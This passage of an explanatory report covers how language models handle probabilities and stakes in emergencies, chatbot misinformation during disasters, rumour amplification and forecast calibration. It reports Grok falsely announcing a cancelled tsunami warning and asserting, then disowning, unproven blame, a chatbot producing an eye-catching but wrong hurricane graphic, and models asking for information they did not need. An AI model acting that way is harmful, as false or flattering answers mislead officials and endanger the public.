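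If a missed flood is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for evacuating is 9%, so the model should have advised waiting at its 6% estimate, but at 12% it advises evacuation. In effect, the model has counted the stakes twice, once in the threshold and once in the probability. An official using the 6% estimate would evacuate only if a missed flood were at least about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If the safety officer forwards the 12% to the treasurer, the treasurer will take it for a purely factual estimate of the flood risk.

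A model can also keep its estimate at 20%, well above the 9% threshold for acting, and still advise waiting. Officials can correct this themselves by comparing the estimate with their threshold. That comparison can't correct a distorted estimate, but officials can avoid the distortion by asking for the forecast in a separate conversation where they don't mention costs.

### Measuring the shift

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues measured both failures. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine breakdowns, and wrote a short description of each case. They first asked a model only for the probability of the event, five times in separate conversations. The average of its answers was the model's *reference belief*.

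In a new conversation, the model got the same description along with a decision, and had to report a probability and an action. The researchers used five pairs of costs, with ratios from one-tenth to ten, which gave thresholds from 91% down to 9%. They described each pair in eight ways, for example as an insurance premium, a bet, or a flat fee set against a larger payment that depended on the event. None of the prompts included the threshold. With two repetitions, this produced 16,000 decisions for each combination of model and prompt style.

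Belief distortion is the average absolute difference between the reference belief and the probability the model gives when it decides. Some difference would appear even in a perfectly steady model, because language models choose their words partly at random. The researchers therefore asked the same questions repeatedly and calculated how large a gap chance alone would produce:

$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

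Here $\sigma_C$ is the spread of a model's answers to the same decision prompt, and $\sigma_A$ is the spread of its answers to the question about evidence alone. The second term is divided by five because the reference belief averages five answers. If both spreads are 5 percentage points, the floor is 4.4 points. A measured distortion of 10 points then leaves an excess of $\sqrt{10^2 - 4.4^2}$, or 9 points. Subtracting the floor directly would remove too much, because independent sources of error add as squares. The correction is approximate, partly because models tend to give round numbers.

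The measure for decisions is the share of actions that contradict the probability in the same answer. If a model lowers its estimate from 20% to 5% when the prompt states the stakes, and then waits because 5% is below the threshold for acting, this measure counts no error. The mistake appears only in the distortion measure, as 15 percentage points.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A bookmaker who offers ten to one against an event presumably thinks it unlikely, and an insurance premium also reflects somebody's estimate of the risk. The researchers assigned the prices themselves, so the prices held no information about the cases, but the prompts didn't tell the models that. A model that lowered its estimate after seeing long odds may have been treating them as evidence. The pooled results don't separate this from a real distortion or from the effect of having to decide.

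### Before and after training

The six models were small and openly available, three each from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. An organisation could run them on its own computers, which matters if patient records must stay on site.

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, their probabilities moved by 16 to 24 points beyond sampling noise, a large shift given that the safety officer's and treasurer's thresholds are only 24 points apart. Between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions also contradicted its own stated probability, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin. Reasoning first reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, but it did not consistently stabilize the probabilities.

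The researchers then *fine-tuned* the models, or trained them further on examples of the desired answers, each pairing the model's own reference belief with the action that follows from it. One version of the training used only the short answer, and another included the written calculation. To see whether the models had learned a procedure or just a format, they kept five subjects out of training, including heart disease and wildfires in Algeria. Each training run also left out two of the eight ways of describing the costs.

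After training on short answers, the excess distortion fell to between 2 and 12 points. It was two to three times as large on new subjects as on familiar ones, while new descriptions of the costs added at most 2 points. Decision errors, by contrast, were about as common on new subjects as on familiar ones but rose when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. When training left out a whole type of payoff, such as both the insurance and the intervention versions, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability.

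An agency that trained a model on floods and then used it for wildfires would therefore need to recheck the model's probabilities. If the agency still used the model for floods but began describing costs as insurance premiums, it would need to recheck the decisions.

Training on written calculations produced the best results on familiar descriptions, with errors below 2% for three models. But when the type of payoff was new, three models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason. They seem to have learned part of the calculation as a template.

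### When a cost is missing

A coherent model must also detect when it has no threshold to apply. In a second task, half of the prompts replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so that prompt length wouldn't reveal the omission.

The student who may drop out, from the first section, is one of these cases. The prompt sets the cost of failing to help at 1,000, but it doesn't give the cost of providing support needlessly, only that the support takes about 45 minutes.

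| | Correctly identified what was missing, if anything | Also made the right decision when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short answer | 11–43% | 30% at most |
| Untrained, with reasoning or a worked example | 87% at most | About 70% for the larger models |
| One model trained on short answers | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Two trained models in sequence | Same as above | 88–99% for five of the six |

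When they gave short answers, the untrained models scored below 50% in the first column, which is what a program that always answered "nothing is missing" would have scored. Training made them good at spotting gaps, but the trained models still got 12% to 27% of the complete cases wrong. Learning to spot gaps and calculate in the same answer seems to have made the calculation harder.

The *routed system* in the last row uses two models. The first, trained to spot missing costs, reads each case. If a cost is missing, it reports a probability, identifies the missing cost and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to the second model, which was trained only on complete cases with written calculations. The second model forms its own probability and chooses an action. With the smallest Gemma model, the routed system came within two points of the single trained model, and it did better with the other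 five.

The rule the models learned is stricter than a sensible adviser would want. If the student has a 90% chance of dropping out, support is the better choice unless the loss from giving it needlessly exceeds 9,000, nine times the loss from failing to help. Nobody would value 45 minutes of an adviser's time that highly, so declining to recommend support would be pedantic. At a 3% chance, support is worthwhile only if the loss from giving it needlessly is below about 31, so the recommendation does depend on the missing number.

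In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models on this more practical rule, using puzzles such as choosing a flat or scheduling a meeting. Some puzzles left out a preference or a shared goal. The model was supposed to choose an option if it was best whatever the missing item turned out to be, and otherwise to ask. Other puzzles had requirements that might be impossible to meet. If they were, the model was supposed to propose changing them.

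GPT-6 Astra was right in 93% of 4,320 puzzles. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 came in puzzles where it already had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 mistakes. These models mostly erred by asking for information they didn't need, whereas the small models had failed to notice that information was missing. In the river district, an assistant with the same habit would ask about the cost ratio at a 60% chance of a flood, even though both officials would evacuate at that probability.

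The form of the request also affected performance. The researchers paired puzzles in which the missing item mattered with similar ones in which it didn't. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 86% of pairs. That rose to 95% when the prompt spelled out the required answer and required supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possibility. An emergency tool could similarly require the model to give its advice at cost ratios of two and ten, and to ask a question only if the advice differs.

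### Larger models are steadier

The small models' failures are a poor guide to the strongest systems. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. They reasoned that if a model's stated probability included everything it had gathered about a patient, adding its diagnosis to that probability wouldn't improve predictions of who was really ill. Yet adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. The models were acting partly on information not reflected in their stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the stronger two.

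The same researchers changed the prompt to say how they would score the probability. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's estimates moved about as much as when the researchers just repeated the original question, while Llama's moved considerably more. This is only indirect evidence about stakes, because a scoring rule for forecasts doesn't make a missed illness worse.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this question more directly, using cases from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. They presented the same decision to models as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet, with thresholds from 5% to 33%. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the prompt called the action a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, was largely free of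 such effects and came closest to the thresholds implied by the prompts. If a high cost ratio had inflated its estimates, it should have acted well below those thresholds.

For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the model's other answers about the case combined. Officials can therefore learn most of what a strong model will do by asking it for one number. They should still ask more than once, because a forecast that rises after someone mentions the stakes may have risen only because the model followed a different line of reasoning. When Smolin and Wilder had two weaker models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model had started with.

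A model can keep its estimate steady and still fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on exam questions worth one point for a right answer and nothing for declining, with a penalty for wrong answers that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models' stated confidence rightly stayed almost constant as the penalty rose, but they kept answering almost every question. On the hardest exam, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or decline matched its own confidence only 26% of the time at penalties of 10 or more.

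Applying the threshold outside the model raised every model's average score on that exam, but all ten averages stayed below the zero a model would have scored by declining every question. The rule relied on the models' stated confidence, which was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, was 89% confident on average, and its confidence was typically about 50 points away from its accuracy.

Wording can also change advice when the probability is fixed. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial and other serious choices. They gave seven models either the chance of a good outcome or the matching chance that it wouldn't happen. "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of not succeeding" are the same forecast, but switching between such wordings changed the recommendation in 32% of cases. Nearly all of these changes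 were into or out of "uncertain", and fewer than 1% of cases flipped between yes and no. Most scenarios didn't fully describe what the person valued, so the models had to use their own default priorities, which the wording apparently influenced.

In a smaller test with three models, stating both probabilities reduced changes in the models' answers from 34% to 7%, about the rate at which their answers differed when the same question was repeated. Telling the models to look past the wording was less effective and left 23%. A flood bulletin for a language model should therefore give both the 20% chance of a flood and the 80% chance of none. More reasoning is a less dependable fix when the values are broad principles instead of numbers. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* that it made the advice of three of four models match their stated values less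 well.

### Advice that assumes one reading of the facts

A model can also go wrong by settling on one version of the facts too early and giving advice that fits only that version. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 questions about ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. None of the questions gave enough information to establish what the other person meant. The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash and judged whether the advice depended on an interpretation that the question didn't support.

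Of the 72 responses, 63 did not keep the uncertainty open, including all 24 from Gemini, 23 from GPT-4o and 16 from Claude. Many of these contained words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still built their advice around a single explanation. In the river district, the equivalent would be to mention that the gauge might be broken and then plan only for a flood.

The figure of 63 probably overstates the problem. One question concerned a friend who hadn't repaid a debt and might have forgotten or be avoiding the subject. Gemini recommended a gentle, direct conversation, which the researchers counted as a failure. But that conversation could be sensible in either case, and under Li and colleagues' rule, an action that suits every possibility needs no further information. One researcher coded the responses, which were collected in March 2025, with no formal check of whether others would agree.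 The study is better evidence of a behavior to look for in newer systems than of how common it is now.

### From two numbers to a real emergency

Most of these tests of losses and probabilities offer two actions and state the losses as numbers. Crisis officials often have other options, such as moving only the hospital, each with its own losses. They are also more likely to tell an assistant "we can't lose anyone this time" than to give it a ratio of ten. To turn that sentence into a number, the model has to make the value judgement itself. A cautious system would propose a ratio, show which action it leads to and ask the official to confirm the ratio.

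Yamin and colleagues' test also did not include two people who state different costs. If the safety officer supplied one ratio and the treasurer another, a model trained on the test might report that nothing is missing, even though the district has not decided whose ratio to use.

The largest gap is that the study didn't test accuracy. Yamin and colleagues compared each model's probabilities only with its own earlier ones, and they deliberately trained the models to repeat those instead of learning from what had happened. A model that answered 50% to every question, whatever the evidence, and then applied the threshold correctly would score perfectly on both measures. If a model produced the doubled flood forecasts that made the treasurer look too cautious, this training would teach it to keep doubling them at every cost ratio.

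## What happens when an AI system repeats false reports during an emergency?

A model whose estimates don't shift with the stakes can still mislead officials if the reports it reads are false. Chatbots that search the web and social media are especially exposed to this. The Pacific tsunami alert of 29 July 2025 is a well-documented case because official bulletins give the time of each change in the warning.

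### The tsunami alert by the clock

The earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula at 1:25 pm, Hawaii time. Bulletins from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) show that the centre put Hawaii under a tsunami watch eight minutes later and upgraded the watch to a warning at 2:43 pm. By then, the estimated magnitude had risen from 8.0 to 8.7 (it later reached 8.8), and an ocean buoy had detected the tsunami. The centre expected the first wave at 7:17 pm.

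During the alert, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm "after data showed no significant waves" and that "Hawaii is safe". Four minutes after that answer, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*.

The false answer would have been easy to check, because the centre numbers its bulletins. Number 3 was the warning at 2:43 pm, and number 4, at 3:51 pm, kept it in force. The centre issued nothing at 3:23 pm. The stated reason also made little sense. The first wave was still almost four hours from Hawaii, so the lack of any impact there proved nothing.

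The evidence about Google is weaker. Social media users reported similar errors in its AI overviews, the summaries that often appear above search results. One critic, who had added "+ai" to the search to make the overview appear, called the text "dangerously wrong". Google replied that Search updates automatically and now showed a dedicated alert. The Star doesn't report how many people saw either company's errors or acted on them.

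The tsunami reached Hawaii at about 7:10 pm and did no major damage. The centre downgraded the warning to an advisory at 10:38 pm, but in *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025), the Kauai Emergency Management Agency told people not to return to the areas they had left. In an 11:25 pm correction to its next release, *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025), the agency said that evacuations were no longer required. In *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, McCreery, the warning centre's director, says the advisory ended at 8:58 the next morning.

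An honest chatbot would have given the last official status, the time of that status and what was still unknown.

| Time of question | Last official status | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 3:30 pm | Warning for all of Hawaii, issued at 2:43 pm, with the first wave due at 7:17 pm | How high the waves would be |
| 8:05 pm | Warning still in force at 8:00 pm, with waves of up to 1.21 metres already measured | Whether later waves would be higher |
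| 10:55 pm, on Kauai | Advisory since 10:38 pm, and a county instruction at 10:50 pm not to return | When people could go home |

At 8:09 pm, a gauge at Kahului on Maui measured 1.74 metres, the highest reading in Hawaii that night. Anyone who had gone back to the harbour after the first waves would have been there when a larger one arrived. The time of the last bulletin matters even when nothing has changed. The centre had promised updates "hourly or sooner", but 68 minutes passed between bulletins 3 and 4, and a chatbot would have been wrong to treat the delay as a cancellation.

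A false "cancelled" report also makes the user's cost ratio irrelevant. The river district's safety officer acts at a 9% chance of disaster and the treasurer at 33%, but neither would act if they believed the danger had passed.

### Safety margins inside a forecast

Some people thought that officials had instead overstated the threat. Steven Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argued this in a column for the news site Civil Beat. Sirens sounded every hour across Oahu, including on south shores. Schools closed early, hospitals cancelled surgery and traffic came to a standstill. He wanted sirens and evacuations tied to particular zones, and feared that people who felt officials were "crying wolf" would ignore a larger tsunami.

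Businger writes that the centre's forecasts identified north- and west-facing harbours as the most likely to suffer, and that civil defence officials failed to pass this on. The centre's bulletins contain no such guidance. They warned that all shores were at risk, whichever way they faced, and that nobody could predict the wave heights. The centre did have model forecasts for individual harbours, as McCreery's slides show, so some of the detail may have been lost before it reached civil defence. Businger also writes that south shores saw no discernible waves, but the gauge at Honolulu, on Oahu's south shore, measured a small wave of 0.33 metres.

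A safety margin inside a forecast mixes a value with a fact. Suppose the best estimate for a harbour is a wave of 1.5 metres. The forecaster adds 50% because an underestimate could kill people, and reports 2.25 metres. The state agency takes that for the scientific estimate and adds its own 50%, and the county does the same. The public hears "5 metres". Each office adds what it considers a modest margin, but together they more than triple the original estimate. The county can't remove the earlier margins because it doesn't know about them.

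The margin also applies one office's priorities to everyone who uses the number, from a hospital that would have to cancel surgery to a captain who can easily take a ship out to sea.

There is still a good case for evacuating widely. A reader who replied to Businger pointed out that tsunamis have wrapped around the islands before, the shape of a bay can greatly amplify a wave, and buoys far out at sea can't measure either effect on a particular beach. Waiting for better data would also have used up the time people needed to leave. In Straight Arrow News' *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July*, one Oahu resident said that evacuating took almost four hours. The first wave was due at 7:17 pm, so a journey that long had to begin by about 3:20 pm. Honolulu's mayor, Rick Blangiardi, said afterwards that there was "no room for hesitation or complacency" once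 an alert went out.

However, the journey took that long partly because so many people were on the road. A Red Cross volunteer spent two and a half hours on a trip that usually takes 15 minutes, and found the shelter full. In a larger tsunami, a needless evacuation on one shore could trap people fleeing another. A false alarm could then lead to deaths, and a rule of always evacuating when in doubt would no longer be enough.

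Officials can be just as cautious without changing the forecast. They can report 1.5 metres, add that waves in some bays could be much higher, and say they are evacuating every shore because they consider failing to evacuate before a dangerous wave far worse than disrupting an afternoon unnecessarily. Businger could then challenge the policy without disputing the science.

Chatbots make it easier to exaggerate a forecast by accident. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes an emergency manager in Alabama who asked a chatbot to help him draw attention to the risk in one county after Hurricane Isaias struck the US Gulf Coast in October 2026. He published the resulting graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike, but it was wrong. Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama, said that the chatbot "did what he wanted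 it to do". It produced a graphic that would get attention, at the expense of accuracy.

### Blame for the Texas floods

When flash floods hit central Texas in July 2025, X users asked Grok who was to blame. Its answer began with "Yes" and blamed President Trump. It said that cuts in 2025 had reduced the national weather agencies' funding by about 30% and their staff by 17%. It said the cuts had made forecasts less accurate and contributed to inadequate alerts for floods that had killed 24 people. After complaints, Grok denied having written the post and said that no evidence yet tied the cuts directly to the deaths. A few days later, ChatGPT answered "no" when asked whether the staffing cuts had led to the deaths.

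Grok's original answer combined several claims that need different kinds of support. Budget and staffing records could confirm or refute the percentages, and would show whether a 30% cut had taken effect or had only been proposed. Rescuers' counts could establish the death toll only for a given hour, since it later reached at least 120.

Whether the cuts contributed to the deaths is also a factual question, but a harder one, because it depends on what would have happened without them. The cuts contributed only if they made the forecasts worse, the worse forecasts weakened the alerts, and stronger alerts would have saved people. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be only 51%. Grok presented the link between the cuts and the deaths as settled while rescuers were still searching.

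Blame also requires a moral judgement. Two people who agree that the cuts caused deaths might disagree about how to divide responsibility between those who set the budget and the local officials who pass on alerts, or about whether a harm nobody foresaw deserves as much blame as one somebody ignored. A better answer would have given the figures with their sources and dates, described the causal claim as unproven, and left the person asking to decide who was to blame.

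### Later incidents and audits

After the mass shooting at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach, Sydney, in December 2025, Grok misidentified people and invented details of the attack, according to OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack*. Its errors affected Ahmed al Ahmed, a bystander hailed as a hero, among others. Three months earlier, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, chatbots reportedly said that he was alive and named the wrong man as the suspect, as AI Incident Database's *Google AI* records. Unlike a false forecast, a false name can lead an angry crowd to target someone.

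Audits give some idea of how often chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that 10 leading tools repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% for 11 tools in January 2026.

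Every test behind these error rates concerned a falsehood, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions. In the 2025 audit, some prompts also assumed that the claim was true or tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Part of the rise also reflects developers' priorities. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. A chatbot that declines more questions repeats fewer rumours but leaves more people without an answer, so developers who change how often it declines reduce one of these failures and increase the other.

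The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a different test in February 2026. Just before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They found 39 major errors in five months. Grok mistook a fire in Glasgow for a missile attack on Tel Aviv. Three models said a gas explosion in Russia had happened in Belfast. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Dismissing real footage could be the most dangerous of these mistakes in a disaster, because it would lead people to ignore real evidence.

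Full Fact doesn't report how many answers were correct, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer's connection to the model instead of the consumer product, and that the prompts linked to social media posts without supplying the images. Google objected that the models were out of date, and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them later. But Full Fact had published its articles by then, and several models cited them when correcting themselves. This suggests that the models' accuracy depended partly on someone having already checked the claims, and nobody will have checked a rumour about a local bridge in the first hour of a flood.

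### How rumours reach professional tools

Emergency agencies can't ignore social media, because posts have helped responders find stranded people and map damage, as Beaty (2025) notes in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*. But false posts reach agencies through the same platforms. During one tsunami alert, AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views.

Suppose someone in the river district posts that the embankment has broken and people are trapped. A program that sorts messages labels the post "urgent" and "rescue needed". Both labels are correct even if the post is false, because the program classifies what a message is about. A good AUC for the program would therefore not show whether the embankment had broken. A map then counts urgent messages by neighbourhood, and a language model summarises the map for officials as "multiple reports of an embankment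 failure". Each step loses some of the information about who saw what.

Some false reports are planted. In August 2026, somebody edited Wikipedia to falsely report the death of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Google's AI-powered search displayed it as fact, according to OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). Euronews reports that false information can also reach AI systems through foreign-linked websites that pose as local news outlets, and through "data voids", subjects on which only people with an interest in deceiving have published anything. A small town could easily be a data void in the first hours of a disaster.

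Rumours can also distort data that nobody took from social media. After the 2023 wildfires on Maui, accounts claimed that the US disaster agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, as Bittle (2026) recalls in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*. If a rumour like that kept people from applying, a tool that estimated need from applications would find the least need where the rumour had spread furthest. (Places that send no reports at all create a similar problem for risk scores.)

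### Many copies of one report

The phrase "multiple reports" is persuasive because independent witnesses really are strong evidence. Suppose the officials think there is a 2% chance that the embankment has broken, which is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose too that a post claiming a break is four times as likely to appear if there has been one as if there hasn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this *likelihood ratio*, $L$, once for each independent report:

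$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L^{n}$$

One post raises the odds to 4 to 49, or a probability of 7.5%. But someone who reposts the claim without looking at the embankment would have done so whether or not it was true, so the repost has a likelihood ratio of one and the probability stays at 7.5%.

| Posts | Probability if each is an independent witness | Probability if all copy the first |
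|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 57% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 7.5% |

At 7.5%, both officials would wait. If the software counted one repost as a second witness, the safety officer would evacuate, and if it counted two reposts as witnesses, the treasurer would too, even though neither official had learned anything new about the embankment.

In practice, reposts usually provide at least a little evidence about whether a claim is true. A neighbour who can see the embankment may refuse to share a false claim about it, so a repost could be weak evidence that the claim is true. But Beaty cites a 2018 MIT study in which false news on Twitter got 70% more retweets than accurate news, so popularity could also be slight evidence against a claim.

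The lack of other witnesses can also be informative. If the embankment runs past a busy street, there might be an 80% chance that someone else would post a separate photograph within an hour of a real break, and only a 5% chance that a convincing one would appear if there was no break. If an hour passes without one, the odds of a break are multiplied by 0.20/0.95, and the probability falls from 7.5% to 1.7%. This reasoning fails if the phone network is down, because nobody could post photographs either way.

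People make the same mistake as the software. The *World Disasters Report 2026*, from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), describes a "familiarity bias", people's tendency to trust information they hear often. An official who has seen the embankment rumour on a phone, on the map and in the morning summary may feel that three sources agree.

### Tracing sources and times

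The remedy is to count original reports instead of posts. A tool can group messages that share wording, a picture or a link, find the earliest one, and treat the group as a single report. It can also search for older copies of a picture. Elmas (2025) used this kind of tracing in *Fake Hawaii 'tsunami' video making waves on Facebook* to show that a video compilation supposedly filmed in Hawaii came from unrelated weather events in other countries.

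Copies of a rumour are getting harder to find by matching words, because a language model can rewrite one rumour in 50 different ways. Chatbots can also add to the copies. If people had reposted Grok's claim about the 3:23 pm cancellation, another chatbot might have treated those posts as confirmation. Even an official account isn't always the original source. The Alabama hurricane graphic would have passed any check that stopped at the county's name, but its information came from a chatbot.

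Some cameras and programs can attach a digital signature to a picture, recording when someone took it, edited it or generated it with AI. Beaty recommends that platforms display these records prominently during emergencies, and that public agencies sign the images they publish. Few platforms make much use of the signatures yet. A valid signature would show that a picture of an old fire was not new, but it wouldn't prove that the caption was accurate, and an unsigned picture may still be genuine.

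Every report also needs the time of the observation, which may be hours earlier than the time of the post. CDAC Network's *The infrastructure of trust* gives the example of a road that is safe in the morning and unsafe by the afternoon. A tool that stored "road open" at 8 am should let that report expire instead of repeating it at 4 pm. But a time doesn't prove that a report is true, since Grok's false cancellation was timed to the minute. The time has to be traceable to a bulletin, a gauge reading or a person that somebody else can check.

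### Publishing before everything is certain

Tracing reports takes time, and rumours spread while agencies check them. At a July 2025 workshop reported by IFRC, aid workers and technologists warned that too much validation delays messages and leaves a gap that harmful information can fill. They concluded that "silence is not neutral" and that misinformation confuses decision makers as well as the public. They advised strengthening the sources that communities already trust instead of trying to rebut every falsehood. These conclusions are practitioners' judgements rather than measured results.

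CDAC Network, whose members work on communication with people affected by disasters, is more concerned about false certainty. It argues that rumours often spread because people are frightened and lack official information, and that a single confident chatbot answer can make a disputed or changing situation look settled. A dashboard may show that a rumour is spreading, but local journalists and responders are more likely to know whether the people repeating it are afraid, joking or trying to deceive. CDAC Network wants people in a crisis to know where an answer came from and what remains uncertain.

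These two positions are compatible if an agency can publish a report without vouching for it. The decision to publish can also lead to a missed event (holding back a true warning) or a false alarm (spreading a false one), so it has its own ratio of harms. A 7.5% chance that the embankment has broken easily justifies a message, though it doesn't justify evacuating the district under either official's priorities. At 4:10 pm, the district could announce that it has one unconfirmed report of a break, that an engineer is on the way to check, and that it will post the result by 4:40 pm even if the engineer finds nothing.

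## How can probabilities for rare disasters be checked?

An engineer can check a report of a broken embankment by going to look, but a single week's outcome can't show whether a 20% chance of a flood was correct, because that forecast is compatible with both a flood and a dry week. Officials have to compare many forecasts with what happened, and severe disasters may be too rare for that.

### The Brier score

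The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the river district has made ten forecasts of minor flooding, five at 20% and five at 80%.

| Stated chance | Outcome | Forecasts | Squared error of each | Total |
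|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No flood | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 20% | Flood | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 80% | Flood | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 80% | No flood | 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |

The errors add up to 2.20, so the Brier score is 0.22. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

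The $N$ forecasts are grouped by stated probability. Group $k$ contains the $n_k$ forecasts that gave probability $f_k$, and floods followed a share $o_k$ of them. Floods followed a share $\bar{o}$ of all $N$ forecasts, here 40%.

*Reliability* measures errors in calibration, so a lower number is better. The 20% forecasts were exactly right, but floods followed only 60% of the 80% forecasts, so reliability is 0.02. *Resolution* measures how far the groups differ from the overall flood rate, so a higher number is better. Here it is 0.04. *Base-rate uncertainty* depends only on how common floods are, and here it is 0.24. The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

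A *reliability diagram* plots how often events happened against their stated probabilities. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The district's 20% forecasts are on the diagonal, but its 80% forecasts are below it because only 60% of those events happened. The diagram should also show how many forecasts each point represents. With only five forecasts at 80%, a well-calibrated system would see three or fewer of the events happen 26% of the time.

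Rare events make the Brier score harder to interpret. The next table uses the district's earlier record of 100 forecasts and ten severe floods, which has a base-rate uncertainty of 0.090.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| Every probability doubled | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Always 0% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.100 |

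The doubled forecasts get the same poor score as a system that always forecasts 0% and so never warns anyone. Halving the doubled forecasts would restore the originals, but no adjustment could make a constant 0% distinguish dangerous weeks from safe ones. This difference is visible only when the overall score is split into its parts.

A low score may also only mean that the event is rare. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test on real-world questions, and was the best model in the sample that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* This score can't be compared with the almost identical one for "always 0%" in the table, because the questions differ. Forecasters therefore often report a *skill score*, the improvement over always stating the base rate. For the district's original forecasts, it is 1 − 0.077/0.090, or about 15%.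 Rainfall forecasts can also score well in dry places because rain is rare there, so *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) scores wet and dry parts of Africa separately.

### Too few disasters

Suppose a system raises ten alerts at 75% and floods follow five of them. If the system is well calibrated, five or fewer floods would follow about 8% of the time, so the officials have some reason to doubt the 75% but not enough to reject it. If floods followed 20 of 40 alerts, the chance of a result that low from a well-calibrated system would be 0.06%, and the officials could be fairly sure that the system overstates the risk. A district with one alert every two years would need 80 years to collect 40 alerts.

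Low probabilities take even longer to check. A flood followed one of the district's 50 forecasts at 2%, which matches the forecast rate exactly. But if the true chance had been 4%, there would still have been a 40% chance of one flood or none.

*CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes a system that gives weekly probabilities of food crises in 43 countries, 90 days ahead. Pedersen, whose company sells subscriptions to the system, promised to keep every forecast public and chose the accuracy measures before the outcomes were known, which prevents the developer from picking a flattering one afterwards. The plan requires 100 forecasts before reporting a Brier score and 500 before drawing a reliability diagram. However, 43 countries produce 500 forecasts in 12 weeks, less time than a single forecast covers. Many of these forecasts would describe the same months of the same hunger season, so they would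 contain much less evidence than 500 independent forecasts.

Pedersen's first test used four past emergencies, including the 2011 famine in Somalia, and produced a Brier score of 0.0066. All four were crises, so a system that always predicted 100% would have scored a perfect 0. Pedersen already knew about these events when setting the model's weights, and rightly calls the results sanity checks.

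### Ways to get more evidence

Agencies can pool forecasts from several regions to get more cases to check. If ten districts each issue four alerts giving a 75% chance of flooding, there are 40 alerts to check, but pooling them assumes that 75% means the same thing everywhere. Suppose floods follow all 20 alerts on rivers with good gauges and ten of the 20 on other rivers. The total is 30 out of 40, so the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated, although they are too low for the rivers with good gauges and too high for the others. Pooling also counts one storm several times if it floods several districts.

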